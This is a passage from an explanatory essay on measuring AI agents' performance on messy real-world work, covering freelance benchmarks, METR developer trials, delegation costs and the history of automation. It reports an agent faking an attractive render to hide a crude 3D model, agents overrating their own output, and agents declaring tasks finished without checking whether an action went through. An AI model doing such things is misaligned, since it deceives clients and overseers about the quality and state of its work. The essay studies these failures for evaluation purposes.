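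The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Out of 240 projects, 2.5% is 6 and 41.3% is 99. The July figure was briefly less certain because US export controls interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 projects. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the first published score was 16.1%, and it would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

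Better models account for only part of the rise. In 2025, an average attempt cost $2.34, and agents that operated a desktop had a default limit of one hour. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip when needed, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It had also added a second AI agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the first agent back to fix faults. The center found that agents overrate their own work and that the critic helped. It hasn't published how much of the gain came from each change.

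The critic supplies feedback that the agents of 2025 lacked, so this part of the improvement came from making the task less messy. The comparison is still fair to people, because a company could use the same arrangement. The critic has no more information about the client than the first agent does, so it can catch a corrupt file or a missing page but not a misunderstanding that both agents share.

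Training on the test is an unlikely explanation. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of the projects private, and grading all 240 once takes people roughly 90 to 140 hours, which is far too slow for reinforcement learning. The center tried using an AI judge to speed up grading, but it didn't work well. The center tuned the judge on four older agents until it passed about 3% of their work, as people had. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, when its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. An agent trained with a judge that doesn't open the file would probably have learned to fake more pictures.

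The index doesn't give the share of all freelance work that AI can do, because Mazeika and colleagues left out some categories. Dropping messy categories raised the 2025 figure relative to freelancing as a whole. They also dropped content writing and related work because models could already do much of it, which lowered the figure. The automation rate also counts projects rather than their dollar value. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

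The rise from 6 projects to 99 is still strong evidence that agents are getting better at meeting unstated standards. Judges now accept an agent's work on about two projects in five, even though nobody has explained to the agent what good work looks like. A year ago, it was reasonable to expect taste and professional polish to protect designers and animators for a long time. The rise is much weaker evidence that agents can handle messiness in general. No project includes a client who changes their mind, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an agent could handle one.

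When the center grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, models did no worse on the longer ones. Agents still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a game in real time, which are quick tasks for a skilled person, but they took only a few minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. METR had found something similar on a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, where the price of a job barely predicted whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

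### Work that the testers do themselves

Epoch AI avoids some of the tidying by testing models on its own work. Its staff know what a good result looks like and don't have to turn that knowledge into a scoring program. In November 2026, Hong reported hand-graded results for six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

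GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are nearly level on the index, but on Epoch's work Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. The benchmark scores evidently did not capture this large difference. The models' weaknesses also looked like problems with unstated goals and missing feedback. On research tasks, they recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them poor judges of their own work.

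This seems to conflict with a 41.3% automation rate because the standards are different. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with a freelancer who got a brief and some files, while Epoch compares them with an employee who knows what the organization is trying to find out. METR's maintainers had the same kind of knowledge advantage over its contractors. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level on one of Epoch's tasks, the analysis of a data center. The pass mark also hides some progress, since a model that averages 82% fails every task, just like one that averages 20%.

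The test is also limited, because Epoch AI is one small research organization and its employees both set the standard and apply it. Few companies could compare their results with Epoch's, because each would have to test agents on its own work.

### Mostly computing

If designers prefer work that is easy to state and check, we would expect them to build far more tests for some occupations than for others. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) tested this using 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. A language model matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to the occupations and work activities in O*NET. People checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten.

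Computing and mathematics dominated the tasks, though they account for only 7.6% of US jobs. Some other kinds of work are also done mostly on computers but received almost no attention:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The same imbalance appeared in the activities. Most tasks involved finding information or working with computers, which together make up only about 5% of work when weighted by employment. Nearly every job involves dealing with other people, but few of the tasks did. Wang and colleagues concluded that designers choose tasks with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to verify.

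Their count weights every task equally, so it measures how the tasks are distributed, not which tests developers care about most. It also measures subject matter rather than messiness. A multiple-choice management benchmark would improve the coverage of occupations without testing anything that makes management hard. Wang and colleagues did try to rate the tasks' complexity, but they used only the number of steps because they found the other two parts of Wood's definition, how steps depend on each other and how the situation changes, too difficult to estimate from benchmark descriptions.

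### The same task with and without one messy feature

Tests on real work samples, such as Epoch's, show that agents fall short but not which component is responsible. Comparing messy tasks with tidy ones doesn't identify the component either, because the two groups also differ in subject, length and difficulty. This was the main problem with METR's messiness scores. A better design is to test an agent on the same task twice, changing one feature the second time while keeping the correct result and the scoring the same. If success drops, the changed feature is the likely cause.

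Some experiments in earlier sections came close to this, including METR's scrambled file names and OpenAI's shortened GDPval prompts. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark around it. They ran 15 models on all 24 tasks in a clean version, with every fact correct from the start. In a second version, one fact was out of date. When the agent first used that fact, it received a notice of what had changed, such as a conference moving forward by a day. By the end, the agent had the same information as in the clean version and had to reach the same result.

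Agents completed 129 of 360 attempts on the clean version and 97 on the corrected one. When the attempts are paired, 52 successes turned into failures and 20 failures turned into successes. If the correction made no difference, those two numbers should have been about equal. But three tasks accounted for 19 of the 52 new failures, and agents did slightly better with the correction on software tasks, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

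The third version tested how agents handle an unclear reply. Twelve of the tasks involve an action that changes something, such as booking a train ticket or issuing a refund. The first time the agent tried it, the system answered only that the request was "submitted" or "pending". The action had actually gone through in half of the runs. An agent that tried again without checking might buy two tickets, and one that didn't check or try again might leave the traveler with none. The agent could avoid both mistakes by looking up the existing bookings.

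| Version of the 12 tasks | Successes |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | 70 of 180 (39%) |
| Unclear reply, the action had worked | 67 of 180 (37%) |
| Unclear reply, the action had not worked | 14 of 180 (8%) |

From the middle row alone, the researchers would have concluded that unclear replies do almost no harm. The agents got the right result there by luck, because they assumed the action had worked. Agents checked what had happened before doing anything else in 63 of the 310 runs with an unclear reply, and successfully retried without checking in another 12. In the other 235 they did neither, and in 214 of those they submitted the task as finished. Even the two best models, which completed 11 of the 12 tasks when the reply was clear, succeeded in only about half of the runs with an unclear one.

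These figures come from models well behind the leaders. All 15 were open-weight models small enough to run on a personal computer or a single graphics card, and one scored zero largely because the software around it couldn't read the format of its commands. The strongest models of late 2026 may well check their bookings, and the same method would work just as well for testing whether they do.

Zhu and colleagues also ran each version of a task only once per model, or once for each of the two hidden outcomes. An agent that succeeds half the time on both versions will get different results on them in half of all pairs by chance. By the formula for the two web pages, detecting a drop from 36% to 27% for a single model takes about 410 runs of each version, or about 17 runs per version of each of the 24 tasks. Comparing results within the same task would reduce the number somewhat.

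Changing one feature at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. A late reply or a price change alone may be harmless, but the two together can lose the furniture maker its offer. Testing every combination of the five components would require 32 versions of each task, compared with six for a clean version and one version per component.

Some features can't be removed without turning the task into a different one. Designers can take the unclear reply out of a train booking, but taking the supplier's reactions out of the box negotiation leaves only a choice among written offers. For tasks like the negotiation, the closest comparison is between kinds of counterparty, such as a simulated supplier that follows a fixed script, a simulated supplier that adapts, and a person. The difference in results between the first two would show how much the reactions matter, and the difference between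 the last two would show how much the simulation leaves out.

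## Changing the task so that a machine can do it

If a test designer removes the supplier's reactions from the box negotiation, the test no longer measures negotiating. The furniture maker, however, wants good boxes at a good price. If the manager stops haggling with one supplier and asks ten for written offers by Friday, the manager can choose among them with a spreadsheet, and no machine has to learn to bargain.

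### Flat floors and tougher tomatoes

A lot of past automation changed the task to suit the machine. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) describes "environmental control" as an alternative to machine learning for jobs whose rules nobody can state. This approach simplifies the surroundings until a machine can do the job without those rules. In car factories, for example, robots install windshields on identical new cars. In 2014, technicians still replaced broken windshields, because removing the glass and preparing an old frame took more adaptability than any robot had.

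Cars also depend on environmental control because they need smooth, hard surfaces that are rare in nature. Roads, parking lots and similar surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 US states, roughly the area of Ohio.

Autor's clearest example is the warehouse robot made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Robots couldn't reliably find and grasp thousands of different products, so Kiva left that part to people. Its robots drove under a rack of shelves, lifted it and carried it across a level floor to a worker, and a laser pointer showed the worker what to pick. Google's early driverless car relied on detailed maps that people had prepared by hand. If it met an unexpected detour, it prompted its human operator to take over, and Autor compared it to "a train running on invisible tracks". Driverless taxis have since gone into service, so simplifying the surroundings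 can also be a step towards building machines that can handle them.

Mechanizing a task may require changing much besides the machine, as it did with California's tomato harvest. Pickers handled the fruit gently and judged which tomatoes were ripe. In the mid-1940s Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began to develop a tomato that would ripen all at once, come off the plant easily and survive rough handling. The engineer Colby Lorenzen worked with him on the harvester from 1949. According to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016), growers also needed flat, well-graded fields with rows at least 600 feet long, so that the machine spent less time turning.

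Growers began using the machine commercially in 1962, but few switched until 1964, when the US government ended its program for Mexican guest workers. Machines could harvest about a quarter of the crop in 1965, and harvested 95% by 1970. Picking by hand had made up almost half the cost of producing the tomatoes. The first harvesters cut that share to 33%, and electronic sorters cut it to 16% by 1979.

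It took breeders well over a decade to develop tomatoes that a machine could harvest mostly without judging ripeness as a picker does. The change worked only for tomatoes meant for canning or sauce. Fresh-market tomatoes still had substantial hand-harvesting costs half a century later.

### What it costs to hand over a job

Office work has its own version of grading the field, and whether it is worth doing depends on how much human time it saves. Checking an AI's work and redoing its failures are only part of the cost of delegating, because somebody also has to explain the job. Handing it over saves time only if

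$$s + c + fR < T$$

where $s$ is the time to specify the job, $c$ the time to check the result, $f$ the chance of failure, $R$ the time to redo the work and $T$ the time to do it yourself from the start.

Here are two versions of a job that takes a person four hours, with invented figures:

| | Tidy version | Messy version |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Check | 0.75 hours | 2 hours |
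| Chance of failure | 40% | 60% |
| Expected time to redo | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 hours | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2.85 hours | 5.9 hours |

The agent saves the person more than an hour on the tidy version of the task, even though it fails two times in five, but it adds almost two hours to the person's work on the messy version.

A better model wouldn't necessarily fix this. Specifying and checking the messy version takes 3.5 hours, so the agent would have to fail less than 12.5% of the time to save any time. If a new model cut the failure rate from 60% to 20%, the total would still be 4.3 hours. If the company instead kept the old model and halved the time spent specifying and checking, the total would be 4.15 hours. With both changes, it would be 2.55 hours.

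Messy work often stays messy because it comes up too rarely to justify the time needed to tidy it. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write the instructions and checks that turn the messy version into the tidy one, and each job then saves 1.15 hours. The company recovers the 40 hours after 35 jobs, which takes eight months for a weekly job but 35 years for a contract that comes up once a year.

The test is pessimistic in one respect, because people often repair a bad attempt instead of starting again. METR estimated that the 15 AI-written changes it rejected in 2025 would take an average of 42 minutes each to repair, while the original developers had needed about 78 minutes per job. An agent that never fully succeeded might therefore still have saved some time, if writing the instructions and finding the faults took less than 36 minutes. The estimate is rough, and METR's staff could compare each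 attempt with a finished human solution, which doesn't exist for new work.

### Developers who were slower with AI

The best evidence on this extra work comes from METR's early-2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

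The programmers spent more time writing prompts, waiting for answers, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work than they saved on writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes on a job that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it.

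The programmers could choose not to use the AI even on tasks where the random draw allowed it. A programmer who could estimate $s$, $c$ and $f$ accurately would have used it only where it saved time, and could hardly have ended up slower. The test for when to use it is easy to write down, but these experts misjudged it even after weeks of practice.

The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks the programmers knew well. This fits the test, because expertise lowers $T$ and leaves less time to save. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

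The follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI and the ten returning ones took 18% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

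Some of these developers had already begun to redesign their work around agents. They told METR that they now chose tasks that suited the AI and worked on something else while an agent was running. Both habits make the gain harder to measure. In a May note, METR (2026) argues that people do different tasks once they have AI, so the time saved on those tasks overstates the value gained. For example, a manager who can get a chart in two minutes will ask for charts that would not have been worth an hour of work. In a survey by METR (2026) the same month, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

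The person who saves time may also not be the one who checks the work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers produced more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output. The data can't show that AI caused all of this, and a large percentage rise in bugs may start from a small number. But they do suggest that a company should count the reviewer's hours in $c$, along with those of the person who gave the agent the job.

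### What a company can tidy up by itself

Some messiness persists only because nobody has spent the time to remove it. Other messiness depends on people the company doesn't control, or on events that haven't happened yet. Most components contain some of both:

| Component | What the furniture maker can fix | What it can't fix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Write down its standards for a web form | A client who won't know what they want until they see a draft |
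| Poor feedback | Write tests for the form, drop sample boxes | Whether relying on one supplier was wise ten years later |
| Reacting counterparties | Ask for written offers on fixed terms | What suppliers decide to offer, or whether they reply |
| Tacit knowledge | Record procedures and past dealings | What the supplier's staff know and keep to themselves |
| Actions that cannot be undone | Work on copies, hold emails before sending | What the supplier remembers after reading a threat |

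Software can now transcribe every phone call, but a year of transcripts isn't much use to an agent that searches by keyword. A search for "discount" will miss the call where the representative said "let me see what I can do before the 30th". Somebody has to turn the call into a short note that gives the fact, the date and who said it. An agent can draft the note, but a person who was on the call has to correct it. Someone also has to add what happened later, such as the price the two sides agreed on. The company has to delete notes that go out of date, since a tip about one representative may be wrong about the next.

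Tests and undo features are more reliable fixes, because the company can try them out before depending on them. Staging copies and delays before sending have the drawbacks discussed earlier, but they don't require anyone outside the company to cooperate.

The messiness that counterparties cause is harder to remove, though a company with enough buying power can limit how they respond. The furniture maker can ask for written offers on its own form, but this works only if several suppliers want its business enough to fill it in. A small customer in a cardboard shortage has to negotiate on the supplier's terms.

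Long time spans are the hardest kind of messiness to remove from a task. A laboratory can speed up the aging of a box, but not ten years of dealings with a supplier. A company can use a substitute measure, such as the share of deliveries that arrive on time, but the agent will then optimize that measure instead of the long-term result.

Clients who discover what they want from a draft are an in-between case. An agent can make ten drafts in the time a person needs for one, so each round of drafting is faster. But the client still has to look at the drafts and may not have time.

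### What the simpler task leaves out

Simplifying a task can remove part of what made the result valuable. According to FERN, a news organization that covers food and farming, the tomato suited to machine harvesting was bland but went into foods with plenty of sugar and salt. The harvester probably saved California's tomato industry, but most growers went out of business. The average tomato farm grew from 91 acres in 1956 to 362 in 1976.

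Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that society got back about ten times what it had spent on developing the system, and that the gains would still have been large if the pickers had been paid for their lost wages. The pickers got no compensation because they had no organization to ask for it.

The furniture maker could also lose something by asking for written offers. Its old supplier once rushed an order without charging extra, perhaps because the two firms had dealt with each other for years. The spreadsheet has no column for such favors, and a supplier who has to win the contract on price every year has less reason to do them.

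METR raises the opposite possibility about code. Some standards, such as thorough documentation, may matter less if agents do most of the maintenance, because agents read and remember differently from people. Dropping those standards would then be no loss. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because such standards seem to help any large project.

### The cases left for people

Automation also changes the work that remains. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied people who supervised automated factories and aircraft. A designer who wants to remove unreliable humans still leaves them the tasks that can't be automated, which may be an arbitrary collection. These include taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched the machine for a year may have become inexperienced.

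After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Companies tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than the operator can, the operator can't check each decision. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it is too large to correct.

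Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because they so rarely give people any practice.

The evidence from recent AI tools is indirect, but some of it is consistent with this. As Claude Code users gain experience, they approve fewer of the agent's actions one by one, though they also interrupt it more often. Developers in METR's follow-up disliked working without AI so much that one compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This suggests reluctance rather than lost skill, but people who avoid working by hand also get less practice.

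In the customer-support study, by contrast, workers kept part of their improvement when the AI assistant was out of service. But while using it, they had still read each question and decided what to send. Bainbridge worried about operators who no longer do the job themselves, which is closer to handing a whole task to an agent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who expected machine learning to pay off only after employers redesigned jobs, also point out that machines tend to take over the tasks whose results are easiest to measure, which leaves people with work that is harder to evaluate. For example, a manager can judge a buyer who places 50 routine orders and handles one difficult negotiation each year. If an agent places the orders, the manager has only the negotiation to go on, and its outcome may have been luck.

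Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Doing one in ten of the tidy four-hour jobs by hand would give up only a tenth of the time saved, and it would keep the buyer in practice at routine work. But the difficult negotiation needs different skills. For rare emergencies, Bainbridge recommended simulators that teach general strategies. The buyer could rehearse against an AI that plays the supplier, but this would be good practice only if the AI behaved like the real supplier.
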